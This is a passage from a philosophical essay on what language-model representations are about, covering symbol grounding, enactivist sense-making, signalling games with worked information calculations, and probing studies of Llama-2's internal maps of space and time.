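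The causal part does not single out the horse, because the causal chain also includes the light and the pattern on the retina, and a lifelike statue can set it off too. The behavioural part relies on a test that we can't give until we know what the symbols refer to. A robot that says "horse" to both horses and statues of them fails if its word refers to horses, and passes if it refers to horse-shaped things.

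Harnad's later emphasis on trial and error helps more. Someone who tries to feed the statue finds out from the result that she was wrong. This provides a standard of correctness that neither the image nor the causal chain did. But then the consequences of her actions determine what "horse" is about, while her senses give her a way to detect horses. This view is close to success semantics, or to teleosemantics if we count the consequences that shaped the detector.

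An example that Harnad borrows from Kripke supports the same conclusion. People might have first applied the word "gold" to fool's gold, identifying it by the shiny yellow look it shares with real gold. Even if every early sample had been fool's gold, Harnad says, "gold" would still have been the right word for what they had been trying to pick out. If he's right, the features they could detect didn't settle what the word meant, and its meaning depended partly on what they were trying to do.

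Vision-language models illustrate the objection. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe how these models learn to predict whether an image and a caption belong together, and so come to represent the word "coconut" and photographs of coconuts by similar vectors. If every caption in the training data had swapped "coconut" and "pineapple", training would have worked just as well, and the models would have paired "coconut" with photographs of pineapples. The pairing reflects which words and images occur together in the data, and it can't ground anything unless the image vectors already have content of their own. This is why they think training on images is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference.

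O'Regan and Noë can give a better reply than the other theorists, since a sensorimotor contingency relates a movement to a change in input by way of the object, rather than linking two internal states. When someone walks around a coin, its roundness is part of what makes the law relating her movement to her input hold. But a virtual-reality headset can make the image of a coin widen and narrow in the same way, and we want to say that the wearer seems to see a coin where there isn't one. The law holds in both cases, so it can't be what makes her wrong. Reaching for the coin would expose the mistake, but then the account again depends on success and failure in action.

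### Whether a robot would be enough

*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, which Floridi wrote with Yiyang Jia and Fernando Tohmé, takes a similar objection much further than Coelho Mollo and Millière do. The three agree with Harnad that language models have no grounding of their own and depend on text written by people who have it, which they follow him in calling "epistemic parasitism". In their formal model, an arrow from a person's situation to the world, x: H → W, represents experience. The language model's route has no such arrow, and a human reader supplies the last step, from the output to what it means.

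Floridi and his co-authors conclude that language models *circumvent* the grounding problem, while Harnad prefers to say that the models cheat. He also thinks their experience arrow leaves out too much, because grounding requires the ability to do things with what words name, not just to receive input from it. The two sides also differ over what people have that models lack. Besides perception and causal connection, Floridi and his co-authors include taking part in a community whose members ask each other for reasons and hold each other responsible. Harnad's account of grounding does not require this.

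Harnad disagrees most with Floridi and his co-authors about robots. Harnad holds that a robot that passed T3 would be grounded. Floridi and his co-authors leave open whether rich enough contact with the world could ever count as grounding, but they deny that current robots have it. A camera delivers pixels and a touch sensor delivers numbers, so on their view the robot only relates some representations to others. They group pictures and sensor readings with text, as content that people have already grounded.

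This fits photographs from the internet, which people chose to take and label, but it fits a robot's own camera much less well. When the robot knocks a cup off a table, nobody composed the frames that show the cup falling, and the frames would have been different if the cup had stayed on the table. Human eyes also turn light into signals before the brain processes it, so if processing signals were enough to cut a system off from the world, people would be cut off too.

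Floridi, Jia and Tohmé answer that people have experience and robots don't, which makes grounding depend on consciousness. In 1990, Harnad treated grounding and consciousness as separate. He thought a machine that passed his tests would have symbols with meanings of their own, but might not have captured what meaning is like for the person who has it.

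## Enactive accounts, on which meaning needs a living agent

Floridi and his co-authors distinguish people from robots by whether they have experiences, while *enactivists* think the important difference is life. In their view, things can matter to a bacterium but not to a chatbot. The biologist Francisco Varela, the philosopher Evan Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch set out the view in *The Embodied Mind* (1991). They argued that a creature's body and its history of acting help determine what there is for it to perceive, and they rejected the idea that the mind's basic job is to copy a world that is already there. Thompson's *Mind in Life* (2007) tied this to biology. The central notion is *sense-making*, in which a living agent treats its surroundings as good or bad for its own survival. O'Regan and Noë described how an agent's input changes as it moves, and enactivists want to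 know why any of those changes should matter to the agent.

### A bacterium in a sugar gradient

A bacterium is too small to compare the amount of sugar at its two ends, but it can still move to where there is more. Antikythera's *Survival* describes the method, which the biophysicist Howard Berg and his colleagues studied in the 1970s. The bacterium swims forward, tumbles, and sets off in a new direction. It tumbles more often when the sugar concentration around it is falling than when it is rising. If its runs towards the sugar average two seconds and its runs away average one, it will gradually get closer.

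A toy boat could follow the same rule to reach a lamp. According to Thompson and Stapleton (2008), in *Making Sense of Sense-Making*, the difference is that sugar is food for the bacterium. It is food because the bacterium's metabolism needs it, not because of anything in the sugar molecule by itself, and that need also makes more sugar better than less. The boat has nothing comparable to a metabolism that would make light good for it.

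Enactivists explain this need by the bacterium's *autonomy*, which has two parts. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012), in *The Enactive Approach*, present it as something a scientist could test for. She interferes with one process at a time and notes which others stop. Turning a thermostat's dial only changes the temperature, whereas unplugging the air conditioner ends temperature control altogether, so the power supply *enables* the control. A set of processes has *operational closure* when

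for every process P in the set, another process in the set enables P, and P enables another process in the set

In a cell, the membrane holds the chemicals of metabolism together, and metabolism produces the components that repair the membrane. These processes can still depend on things outside them, as plants depend on the sun.

The other part is *precariousness*. A process in the set is precarious if it would stop without the rest of the set, whatever outside support remained. Di Paolo and Thompson add this condition because closure alone is too easy to find. In some computer simulations, each cell of a grid keeps its state only because its neighbours keep theirs, but nothing in the grid is at risk of running down. A living cell is always decaying and lasts only because its processes keep making up for one another's decay.

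A system could be autonomous and still do nothing except survive or die. Thompson and Stapleton therefore also require *adaptivity*, the ability to regulate activity according to whether conditions are getting better or worse. The bacterium does this when it swims towards more sugar, which is why its swimming counts as sense-making. It doesn't have to feel anything to do this. In *Could All Life Be Sentient*, Thompson accepts a gap between responding to what is good or bad and feeling it as pleasant or unpleasant.

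### Rejecting the question of reference

Di Paolo and Thompson hold that basic cognition consists in establishing what is relevant to an agent's survival, not in representing how things are, so they don't look for a state of the bacterium that is about sugar. Thompson and Stapleton think cognition is a relation between the whole animal and its surroundings, so it's a category mistake to call what happens inside a system cognitive. On their view, processes in the brain only help make cognition possible. They quote Ezequiel Di Paolo's comparison with being a twin, which we can't detect by inspecting the baby alone, however closely we look.

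Comparing cognition to being a twin leaves open whether internal states have content. Being a twin depends on somebody else, but it is still a fact about the baby. Many theories treat content the same way, including Putnam's account of "water". If cognition is a relation, we may be unable to find out what an internal state is about by examining it alone, but it could still be about something.

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin argue for that stronger conclusion in *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013). They hold that a state has content only if it presents things as being a certain way, so that it can be true or false, or at least accurate or inaccurate. A tree's rings vary with its age, but they aren't true or false. Frogs that snapped at flies left more descendants, and this history of selection makes flies the target of the snapping. Hutto and Myin accept this but deny that having a target amounts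 to having content, because the history doesn't settle whether a frog takes its target to be a fly, a meal or a small dark thing. On their view, basic minds have no content, and neither does much of what people do when they perceive and move skilfully. They think content arises only with shared practices, above all public language, in which people can correct one another.

Advocates of teleosemantics can reply that a response has a truth condition if there is a circumstance in which it succeeds. But a heart that stops has also failed to do what it was selected to do, and we don't call it false, so they need to say what the frog's state has that the heart lacks. Their best answer is probably that other parts of the frog use the state to fit the frog's behaviour to its surroundings. Hutto and Myin think this is still only a response directed at the right target, so the two sides disagree about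 how much a state must do to count as a claim about the world.

If Hutto and Myin are right, neither the coconut pattern nor an edge-detecting neuron is about the thing it responds to, so their argument doesn't put language models at a disadvantage to animals. On their account, whether the model's words have meaning is a separate question that depends on whether the model takes part in the shared practices.

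Gregoromichelaki and Mills (2025), in *Process and Dynamics in AI and Language Use*, reject the grounding problem. They treat words as relatively stable things that constrain what people do together and, like Bickhard, describe what a word contributes in terms of the actions it makes possible. They therefore see no need for a further link between the word "coconut" and coconuts. Unlike most enactivists, they are willing to recognise non-biological agents.

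The two sides often use "meaning" for different things. A letter from an estranged brother may mean a great deal to someone who hasn't opened it and doesn't know what it says. Sugar means something to a bacterium in this sense. Coelho Mollo and Millière want to know what a state is about, which is more like asking what the letter says. They could be right that the coconut pattern is about coconuts even if, as an enactivist would say, coconuts mean nothing to the model. The two sides would still disagree about language, because enactivists think the use of words grows out of sense-making.

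### What a speaker has at stake

Di Paolo, Elena Cuffari and Hanne De Jaegher extend the account to language in *Linguistic Bodies* (2018). When two people talk, each has her own needs and habits, but the conversation also develops in ways that neither controls, as when an argument gets so heated that both lose their tempers. Talking also changes people over time. *Incorporating Machine-Others* (Cuffari, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran, 2026) gives the example of someone who borrows a phrase that a colleague always uses to end meetings. At first she feels she is imitating him, but eventually the phrase becomes part of how she talks. Borrowing a phrase is very different from swimming towards sugar, and Kartasheva, in *Scaling Up Sense-Making in Enactive Cognitive Science*, observes that enactivists have applied "sense-making" to so many domains that it's hard to tell how the simple and complex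 cases fit together.

Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, apply this view to language models. They think that inflated claims about the models depend on two false assumptions. One is that a language is a complete thing that a model could capture, and the other is that data could contain all of it. They regard language as a way of acting, with three features that language models lack:

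- **Embodiment.** People speak as living bodies, in particular situations.
- **Participation.** Speakers adjust to one another, and to an interaction that none of them fully controls.
- **Precariousness.** Things can go badly, both for the speakers and for the conversation.

Their main illustration is algospeak, the coded language people use on heavily moderated platforms. Someone might write "unalive" instead of "kill" so that a filter won't remove her post, and switch to another word once the filter blocks that one too. She risks losing her audience or her account. A language model can learn from people's posts that "unalive" means "kill", but it has nothing at stake when it uses the word.

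Downes, in *Large Language Models (LLMs)*, objects that nobody claims language models are complete in either sense. He has a point, since no human speaker has a complete grasp of English either. But language models lack the three features whether or not anyone claims they are complete, so this part of Birhane and McGann's argument still holds. It supports their conclusion that language models aren't linguistic agents in the way people are. It would support a conclusion about the content of internal states only if content required that kind of agency.

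Cuffari and colleagues also deny that language models are autonomous, because people maintain them and the training objective that shaped them wasn't a standard of their own. Yet they don't think a chatbot is just another tool, because its users really do converse. They call this *susceptive sense-making*, in which the user takes up and carries the whole meaning of the exchange.

As evidence that this takes effort, they cite a study of early ChatGPT users by Rasenberg, Fischer and Dingemanse. When users said they were about to send files, the chatbot gave a long, useless answer before the files arrived, so users had to start again or learn to warn it in advance. This shows that users did a lot of the work of managing those conversations, but not that they supplied all the meaning. Designing a chatbot to wait for the files also wouldn't make it any more alive.

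### A dilemma about fluency

Language models are awkward for enactivists, because the following four claims can't all be true:

- Fluent, sensible conversation requires sense-making.
- Sense-making requires a living body.
- Language models converse fluently and sensibly.
- Language models don't have living bodies.

The preprint *Sense-Making Reconsidered* argues that either language models make sense of things without biological bodies, or their kind of linguistic competence doesn't need sense-making. It criticizes a book by Adam Frank, Thompson and Marcelo Gleiser (2024), who maintain that no AI system comes close to grasping what is relevant in a situation. According to the preprint, this claim was persuasive in large part because of AI's past failures, and language models have now largely overcome the problem of common-sense knowledge in practice. If they did so without sense-making, it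 is harder to maintain that human thinking is bound up with lived experience. The preprint therefore concludes that language models are a new, non-biological kind of sense-maker, whose embodiment depends on technology.

Enactivists can avoid this conclusion by saying that the competence needs sense-making *somewhere*, but not in the model. Durt, in *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, distinguishes the context in which people use words from the *co-text*, the other words around them. Language models have only co-text, but people wrote it while making sense of their lives, so its patterns can make up for much of the missing context. Durt, Froese and Fuchs, in *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use*, also attribute the models' abilities to such patterns.

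This reply is reasonable, and it explains why past failures of AI were a poor guide, since programs with hand-written rules had no such path to follow. But language models also answer questions that nobody has asked before, so the path has to include general patterns that apply to new cases. If those patterns are enough for a model, we need a reason to think people rely on anything more when they talk. Enactivists can point to how children learn, or to the people who made the patterns, but they can no longer treat fluent conversation as evidence of sense-making.

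The other response is to accept the preprint's conclusion and loosen the link between sense-making and biology. Enactive theory already leaves some room for this. Thompson and Stapleton say that a system could in principle be autonomous without producing its own physical boundary the way a cell does, and they mention nervous systems and social groups as candidates. In the passage they quote, Di Paolo also allows that an agent could be a self-sustaining bundle of habits.

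A chatbot's persona can resemble an autonomous system. Once a chatbot starts answering as a sea captain, its earlier answers keep the later ones in character, and these in turn sustain the persona until someone deletes the conversation. If the developer's standing instructions tell the chatbot to be a sea captain, the persona isn't precarious by Di Paolo and Thompson's test, because it would return in the next conversation without any help from the earlier answers. Without those instructions, the persona comes closer to qualifying, but it would also have to regulate its answers according to whether they help it last, which most personas probably don't do. The network itself is further from autonomy, because its weights would stay on a disk unchanged if nobody ever ran it again.

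### Agents that can run down

Some researchers want to build agents that have something to lose. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) proposes agents that must maintain themselves and may fail. *OpenLife* (2026) applies the idea to language-model agents, and defines life-like autonomy as acting in a way that contributes to one's own continued existence. According to *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), a draining battery or a damaged sensor could give a machine stakes, but only if it affected how the machine controls itself. Telling a chatbot in a prompt that its battery is low wouldn't be enough. The paper also warns that a machine with stakes needn't share human values and could be dangerous.

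The most detailed attempt is Chen and Chen's *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026), which turns Birhane and McGann's three features into engineering conditions. They built a simulated agent with a body that can wear out and a partner that may or may not protect it. The agent learns how different ways of speaking affect the partner's willingness to help, and chooses its words based on how the partner's likely response would affect the rest of its life. In one comparison, Chen and Chen either let damage to the body accumulate or reset the body. When they reset it, the agent's words still affected its partner but no longer affected how long the agent could keep going.

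Chen and Chen count six earlier systems as meeting all three conditions. In one of them, four language-model agents lose power every turn and shut down permanently at zero, but they can negotiate with one another for more. An ordinary chatbot with no memory meets none of the conditions. Chen and Chen's standard for participation is generous. A news recommender meets it because it learns from readers' clicks and they treat choosing articles as a linguistic act, though few readers of *Linguistic Bodies* would call that a conversation.

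Simulated agents are also probably not precarious in the required sense. Suppose a program removes any agent whose energy reaches zero. If we delete that rule, the agent carries on as before. A living cell, by contrast, falls apart unless its own activity holds it together, and there is no rule we could delete to change that. Di Paolo and Thompson similarly argue that a program can model precariousness only in part, and that a model of an autonomous system is not itself autonomous.

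In *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, Beer and Di Paolo (2023) distinguish three types of fragility according to which aspects of a system its definition guarantees and which would fall apart without upkeep. Their example is a glider, a small pattern that travels across the grid in the Game of Life, a simple computer simulation. A stray live cell can destroy a glider, but the grid and its rules never wear out. Chen and Chen's agent could likewise be fragile in some respects and not in others.

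A physical robot would be fragile in more ways, since its battery drains whether or not a programmer has written a rule about it. But a robot with a flat battery can sit intact on a shelf until someone charges it, whereas a starved bacterium eventually falls apart. *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (2026), which describes an agent that acts on its bodily needs, cites the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who links consciousness to life. Seth accepts that robots might have real needs for energy and repair, though they wouldn't produce themselves as cells do. If such needs are enough for sense-making, the barrier for machines is practical.

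### What survival leaves undecided

Even if engineers built a fully precarious language model, we still wouldn't know what its coconut pattern was about. The same problem arises with bacteria. They can find warmth by the same method they use to find sugar, and both may help them survive. Their precariousness explains why warmth and sugar are good for them, but not why one internal state would be about sugar and another about warmth. To explain that, we have to look at what triggers each state, or at what each state leads the bacterium to do.

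Precariousness does help explain error. Some chemicals excite a bacterium's sensors although it can't use them as food. Di Paolo and Thompson report that researchers long assumed bacteria follow such signals whether or not they are hungry, but that in some species the useless chemicals don't attract them. If a bacterium did swim towards one, its effort would be wasted because of its own metabolism, whatever its ancestors did and whatever an observer thought. That is a reason to describe its state as being about food rather than about anything that excites its sensors.

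Survival is too broad a standard. Poisoned sugar, like the frog's poisoned fly, would harm the bacterium even though its state about sugar was correct. If we insist that the state is false because the result is harmful, then it must have meant something like "this is good for me", and the state that tracks warmth would mean the same. Beliefs with no bearing on survival, such as the one about the year of Peano's death, are also a problem, as they were for interactivism. An enactivist can reply that the believer belongs to a community that cares about getting dates right. That may explain why an error would matter to her, but not what she would be wrong about.

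Chen and Chen's comparison suggests the same thing. Suppose their agent has a state that tracks how its partner responds to pleading. Resetting the body removes what the agent had at stake, but the partner responds to pleading as before, so there's little reason to think the state is now about something else. This is only an illustration, because Chen and Chen tested what the body contributes to the agent's future, not what the agent's states are about.

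What an agent's survival depends on could still affect what its states are about. Imagine two chatbots that will break down without maintenance. One gets maintenance by being right about coconuts, and the other by pleasing its users. They are equally precarious, but accurate information about coconuts helps the first survive, while information about what users like to hear helps the second. To decide what their states are about, we'd have to ask which facts their maintenance depends on, much as we had to ask which facts fine-tuning rewards.

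## When the two accounts assign one state different contents

A state inside an agent can be closely tied to something in the world and only loosely tied to what the agent does, or the other way round. Reference-based and action-based accounts don't obviously disagree about what such a state means, so a case simple enough to calculate is useful.

### A sender and a receiver

The model comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who in 1969 described what are now called *signalling games*. Skyrms and Barrett (2019), in *Propositional content in signals*, give the example of a man who phones his wife to ask whether it's raining where they plan to meet. She can see the weather, he has to decide whether to take an umbrella, and both are better off if he chooses correctly. In general, a *sender* observes the state of the world and sends a signal. A *receiver*, who observes only the signal, chooses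 an act, and the payoffs depend on how well the act suits the state.

Lewis assumed rational players who already had thoughts about their situation, so his model couldn't explain how meaning begins. In *Signals* (2008 draft, published as a book in 2010), Skyrms replaces rational choice with evolution or trial and error. In one model, the sender has an urn for each state, containing a ball for each signal, and the receiver has an urn for each signal, containing a ball for each act. Each player chooses by drawing a ball from the relevant urn, and after every success adds another ball of the same kind to that urn. With two equally likely states, two signals and two acts, mathematicians have proved that the players are certain to approach a perfect code. Neither player has to mean anything by a signal at the start, and chance decides which signal goes with which state.

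The sender and the receiver can also be parts of one system. Godfrey-Smith (2012), in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, thinks they correspond at least roughly to perception and action in a simple creature, but he doubts that neurons in brains like ours clearly fit the model. We could treat the layers that produce the coconut pattern as the sender and the later layers as the receiver, though they may not clearly fit the model either.

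### Two measurements of one signal

Skyrms measures information by how far a signal moves probabilities. For each state of the world, and for each act, he takes

log₂ [P(state | signal) ÷ P(state)]

log₂ [P(act | signal) ÷ P(act)]

The signal's informational content about the world is the list of these values for the states, and its content about action is the list for the acts. He calculates the *amount* of each kind of information by averaging its list, weighting each value by the probability of the corresponding state or act given the signal.

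Suppose a monkey is as likely as not to have a leopard nearby. Another monkey calls with probability 0.9 if there is a leopard and 0.1 if there isn't. The listener climbs a tree with probability 0.6 if she hears the call and 0.4 if she doesn't. The call raises the probability of a leopard from 0.5 to 0.9, and the probability of climbing from 0.5 to 0.6, so it carries

0.9 × log₂(0.9 ÷ 0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits about the world

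0.6 × log₂(0.6 ÷ 0.5) + 0.4 × log₂(0.4 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 0.03 bits about action

A perfect code would carry one bit about leopards and one bit about what the listener will do. Someone who overheard this call would learn a lot about leopards but almost nothing about what the listener was going to do, because the call is reliable but listeners mostly ignore it.

If we swap the figures, the caller is unreliable and calls with probability 0.6 if there is a leopard and 0.4 if there isn't, but the listener climbs with probability 0.9 if she hears the call and 0.1 if she doesn't. The call now carries 0.03 bits about the world and 0.53 bits about what the listener does. The original call might therefore seem to be a report and the swapped one an order.

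But the listener does equally well in both cases. The probability that she climbs when there is a leopard is

0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58

and swapping the figures only changes the order of the multiplication. The probability that she stays down when there is no leopard is also 0.58. Without any signal, she could be right only half the time. So the call is worth the same to her in both cases, and for the same reason, which is that it makes her a little more likely to be up a tree when there is a leopard. If a signal's content depends on what makes it worth having, both calls mean "leopard". If it depends on how the signal changes the probabilities, the swapped call hardly means anything about leopards.

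The 0.53 bits about action don't make the call an order, either. A bystander could use them to predict the listener's behaviour, but Godfrey-Smith points out that a receiver has no use for information about how the probabilities of its own acts have changed. He thinks signals in such simple systems have imperative content, like "climb!". To show that the call is an imperative, and not just a basis for prediction, we need a further fact, such as that monkeys still make it because it gets others to climb.

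### What the figures leave out

Skyrms notes that both kinds of information can be at their maximum while the receiver always does the wrong thing. If monkeys always climbed when they heard nothing and stayed on the ground when they heard a perfectly reliable leopard call, a bystander could use the call to predict both the leopard and the monkeys' response, but the monkeys would be in danger whenever a leopard came. Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, make the general point that signals have the same informational content whether they are useful or disastrous.

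The figures also don't measure causation. *Signals that make a difference* argues that signals can help explain their own origins only if they affect acts, rather than merely carry information about them. A deaf monkey who sees the leopard for herself will tend to climb when others call, so the call carries information about her climbing without affecting it. For this reason, researchers measuring real features of AI models need interventions as well as probes.

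The most serious omission is error. One in ten of the original calls comes when there is no leopard. Skyrms calls this misinformation, because the signal has raised the probability of a state that isn't the actual one. Godfrey-Smith suggests measuring how far a signal is from the truth by

−log₂ P(actual state | signal)

which gives 0.15 bits when there is a leopard and 3.32 bits when there isn't. That is a sensible measure of how misleading a call was. However, if its content is "probably a leopard, 90 per cent", the call isn't false when there happens to be no leopard, any more than a forecast of a 90 per cent chance of rain is false on a dry day.

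Fireflies show why biologists want something stronger. Female *Photinus* fireflies flash in a certain pattern when they are ready to mate. Hungry female *Photuris* fireflies copy the pattern and eat the males that come. If the flash's meaning is just the information it carries, it means "willing mate or hungry predator", which is Dretske's disjunction problem again. Skyrms and Barrett (2019) accept that falsehood would be impossible if this information were the meaning. They suggest taking the content from situations where the sender and receiver have a common interest. The flash then means "willing mate" even if most flashes come from predators.

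In *Propositional content in signalling systems*, Birch takes a signal's content to be the information it would carry in the nearest equilibrium where each state has its own signal. Shea and colleagues define a signal's *functional content* by the states in which it leaves both sender and receiver better off than they would be without signalling. A firefly's flash benefits both when it comes from a willing mate but only the sender when it comes from a predator, so its functional content is "willing mate".

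We can apply this definition to the monkeys if we assume that a correct response gives each of them a payoff of one unit and that neither can get rid of her own mistakes. (Shea and colleagues restrict functional content to systems that selection keeps at an equilibrium.) Without signals, the average payoff is 0.5. After a call, the payoff is above that average when there is a leopard (0.6 in the original case and 0.9 in the swapped one) and below it when there isn't (0.4 and 0.1). So the functional content is simply "leopard" in both cases, and one call in ten is false in the original case and four in ten in the swapped one.

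All three proposals account for error by bringing in the players' interests, so they no longer rely on information alone. But this doesn't show that informational content was a mistake. Shea and colleagues treat both kinds of content as useful for separate purposes. Informational content concerns what we can infer from a signal, and the other kind concerns why animals keep using it. On this view, "90 per cent leopard" and "leopard" are compatible. The accounts disagree only if both are used to answer the same question, such as whether a particular state is mistaken.

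### Fly, food or snap

A frog provides the standard case of such a disagreement. Its visual system responds to small, dark, moving things, and the frog snaps at them. The state in between might mean that there is a small dark thing, a fly or some food in front of the frog, or it might mean "snap now". These readings give different verdicts on four situations:

| Situation | "Small dark thing there" | "Fly there" | "Food there" | "Snap now" |
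|---|---|---|---|---|
| The frog snaps up a fly | true | true | true | obeyed |
| The frog snaps at a lead pellet | true | false | false | obeyed |
| The frog snaps at a moving scrap of dark meat | true | false | true | obeyed |
| A fly passes, but an injured frog can't snap | true | true | true | not obeyed |

If content depends on what the frog can detect, the best candidate is "small dark thing", since the frog can't distinguish a fly from a pellet. If it depends on what makes snapping worthwhile, the best candidate is "food". "Fly" is the weakest candidate, though it is probably the label most observers would use. The frog doesn't detect that something is a fly, and flies have helped frogs only because they are edible. Artiga's *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* argues that existing theories can't settle the choice, and develops an explanation-based version of teleosemantics to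 do so.

"Snap now" is an instruction, whereas the other three are descriptions. A frog that snaps at a pellet has carried out the instruction perfectly, even though snapping did the frog no good.

### Describing and directing at once

Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, explains the difference with the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a grocery list, which can be a shopping list or an inventory. If the list doesn't match what is in the bag, the shopper should change the contents of the bag if it is a shopping list, but someone should correct the list if it is an inventory. In Millikan's terms, a *directive* representation has the function of getting its users to bring about what it represents. A *descriptive* representation has a truth condition, which must hold for its users to succeed in the normal way when they rely on it.

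Millikan thinks the simplest representations both describe the world and direct action. She calls them *pushmi-pullyu representations*, after the Doctor Dolittle animal with a head at each end. When a hen finds food, she calls her chicks. The call's function is to bring them to eat, so it means "come here and eat". Coming helps them only if there is food, so it also means "there's food here". The frog's state could likewise mean both "food there" and "snap now", so we don't have to choose between them.

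Such a representation isn't just a description and an instruction joined together. A chick that got only the description would have to combine it with a desire to eat and work out what to do, and one that got only the instruction would have to combine it with facts. Millikan therefore regards pure descriptions and pure instructions as later and more sophisticated. She thinks people still have some pushmi-pullyu representations, including intentions. Someone who intends to catch the noon train goes to the station because of that intention, and in planning the rest of her day she can also rely on it as a description of where she'll be.

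Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, argues that Millikan can't limit pushmi-pullyu representations, which both describe and direct, to simple cases. On her kind of theory, every representation has a consumer that uses it. Its descriptive content comes from the condition that the consumer's success depends on, and its directive content comes from the effect it is supposed to have on the consumer. Every representation therefore has both, so the belief that Peano died in 1932 would also be an instruction. One reply is that a state directs only if it is tied to a particular response. Artiga answers that what a consumer does with a state also determines its descriptive content, so a state without particular effects wouldn't describe anything definite.

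In one of Millikan's examples, someone's belief that there is an umbrella in the closet can help her keep dry or work out whether Susan returned it. Both uses require the umbrella to be there. This suggests that the belief can get its descriptive content from what its different uses have in common, without containing an instruction to do any of them. Artiga could still call the whole range of uses an instruction, but then we would learn very little about a state from its directive content.

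### Tests for the two kinds of content

Lewis proposed a test based on who has to deliberate. If only the receiver has to work out what to do, the signal is indicative, or descriptive. If only the sender has to, it is imperative, and if either description fits, it is neutral. Huttegger (2007), in *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives*, builds this into a signalling game and applies the test to animals. Of the monkey alarm calls that Seyfarth, Cheney and Marler described, the leopard call looks imperative because listeners climb at once, and the snake call looks indicative because they still have to decide what to do. California ground squirrels seem to have one call for hawks and another for ground predators, but they sometimes use the "hawk" call for a nearby ground predator and the other call for a distant hawk. Huttegger suggests that the "hawk" call is for emergencies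 and the other leaves time to decide.

*Marking Indicatives and Imperatives* (Chen 2025) reports Kevin Zollman's objection that the signals in Huttegger's game carry perfect information about both the state and the act. Zollman's test requires a signal to carry more information about one than the other. Suppose Ann should cook and Bob should drive when it's wet, and they should swap when it's dry. A friend could send both of them "wet", which identifies the weather but goes with two different acts. Or she could send one "cook" and the other "drive". Each message then identifies what its recipient should do, but "cook" alone doesn't reveal the weather, because it goes to Ann on wet days and Bob on dry ones. By this test, "wet" is indicative and "cook" is imperative.

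Neither monkey call passes the test, because neither carries perfect information about anything. A graded version of the test would make the original call mostly descriptive and the swapped one mostly directive. In Lewis's simplest games, a perfect code carries full information about both the state of the world and the receiver's act. *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning* (Franke, 2012) describes the signals in such a code as apparent hybrids.

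Chen asks instead whether a message alone determines the right act. If the receiver must also consult something else, the message is indicative. In his game, the sender's messages have two parts, and simulated players can learn to use one part to mark whether the other is sufficient. About a third of the pairs that reached one of the efficient codes he studied ended up with such a marker. Chen accepts that someone could interpret the marker as just another description of the world.

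These tests can conflict with Millikan's classification. If a rat has learned to press a lever when a light comes on, but does so only when hungry, Millikan would still classify its state as pushmi-pullyu. By Chen's test it is descriptive, because the light alone doesn't determine what the rat should do. The coconut pattern would also be descriptive by his test, since its effect on the next token depends on the rest of the text. A pattern that made a chatbot refuse a request regardless of the rest of the conversation would be directive.

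### How much the action side decides

On Millikan's view, and on success semantics, the action side determines content. The frog's state is about food because snapping succeeds only if it catches food, whatever the frog's eyes can distinguish. But success also requires a working stomach, and we don't want to say that the state is about the frog's stomach. Millikan counts only the conditions that the least detailed explanation of past successes must include, and it's debatable whether such an explanation can leave out the stomach.

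This problem is easier if action only narrows content. The state carries information about small dark things, flies and food, and the frog's use of the state selects food as its content. The stomach is not a candidate, because what the frog sees carries no information about it. This seems the most plausible option for the frog, though it requires a good account of information as well as of success.

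Action might also only *show that the state is a representation*. Artiga describes theories, such as Karen Neander's, on which a state's content depends only on what the mechanism that produces it is supposed to detect. On such a theory, the snapping can still be evidence that the state does a job in the frog. But the state is then about small dark things, so a frog that snaps at a pellet has had bad luck without making a perceptual mistake.

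Suppose the coconut pattern appears in a passage about a bowling ball and makes "milk" more likely as the next word. If the pattern is supposed to detect only a certain kind of wording, and the passage has that wording, there is no error. If action narrows its content, we have to find out which of the things it carries information about makes it useful in recipes, translations and answers. If action fixes its content and success means predicting the next word, there may not be an error either, because the next word might be "milk" if, for example, the bowler has stopped for a drink.

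## Whether models use the worldly structure found inside them

To decide what the coconut pattern is about, we would need to know what it carries information about and how the model uses it. Researchers can study both in real networks. If a probe can read a property off the activations, the activations carry information about that property, at least on the looser definition. Researchers can also intervene on a state to test whether it affects behaviour in the way action-based accounts require. Neither technique shows why training kept the state, so accounts based on selection history need further evidence.

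### A map of the world in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for a map inside Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta. They gave the models the names of 39,585 places around the world and recorded the activations at the last token of each name. They then trained a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

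predicted latitude = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

A second set of weights gives the longitude. The probe's predictions for places left out of its training had an R² of 0.91 for the largest model, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Similar probes reached 0.84 for the years historical figures died, but only 0.36 for locations within New York City. More complex probes did hardly any better, so the information seems to be in a simple form.

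Even a simple probe can do some of the work itself. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that the model might only register which country a place is in. The probe could then learn a typical latitude for each country from its training examples:

latitude ≈ −10 × (in Peru) + 62 × (in Norway) + …

This would put every Peruvian town near the middle of Peru. The map would look reasonably accurate, but its geometry would come from the probe rather than the model.

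Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether models have spatial features of their own by training probes with one country left out at a time. When no country was left out, the probe for the largest model put about 7 per cent of other places closer to a place's true location than it put the place itself. For countries the probe had never seen, the figure was 16 per cent, while guessing would give 50 per cent. The probe tended to put a missing country in the right direction but not in the right position. They call this weak evidence that the model has spatial features, because it might instead have features for larger regions, such as continents.

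To test whether the model uses this information, they intervened on individual neurons that tracked place or time. Fixing one "time neuron" at different values changed the decade that a smaller Llama-2 model predicted for a famous song, film and book. Setting a "space neuron" to zero made the model worse at predicting the word "Europe" in a sentence about Mount Etna.

These neurons affect the output, but not always in the way their labels suggest. Setting another time neuron to zero worsened the model's predictions most in sentences about singles from the early 1990s, usually just before an album title. The neuron's activation varies with dates, but its main role may be to help the model recall albums.

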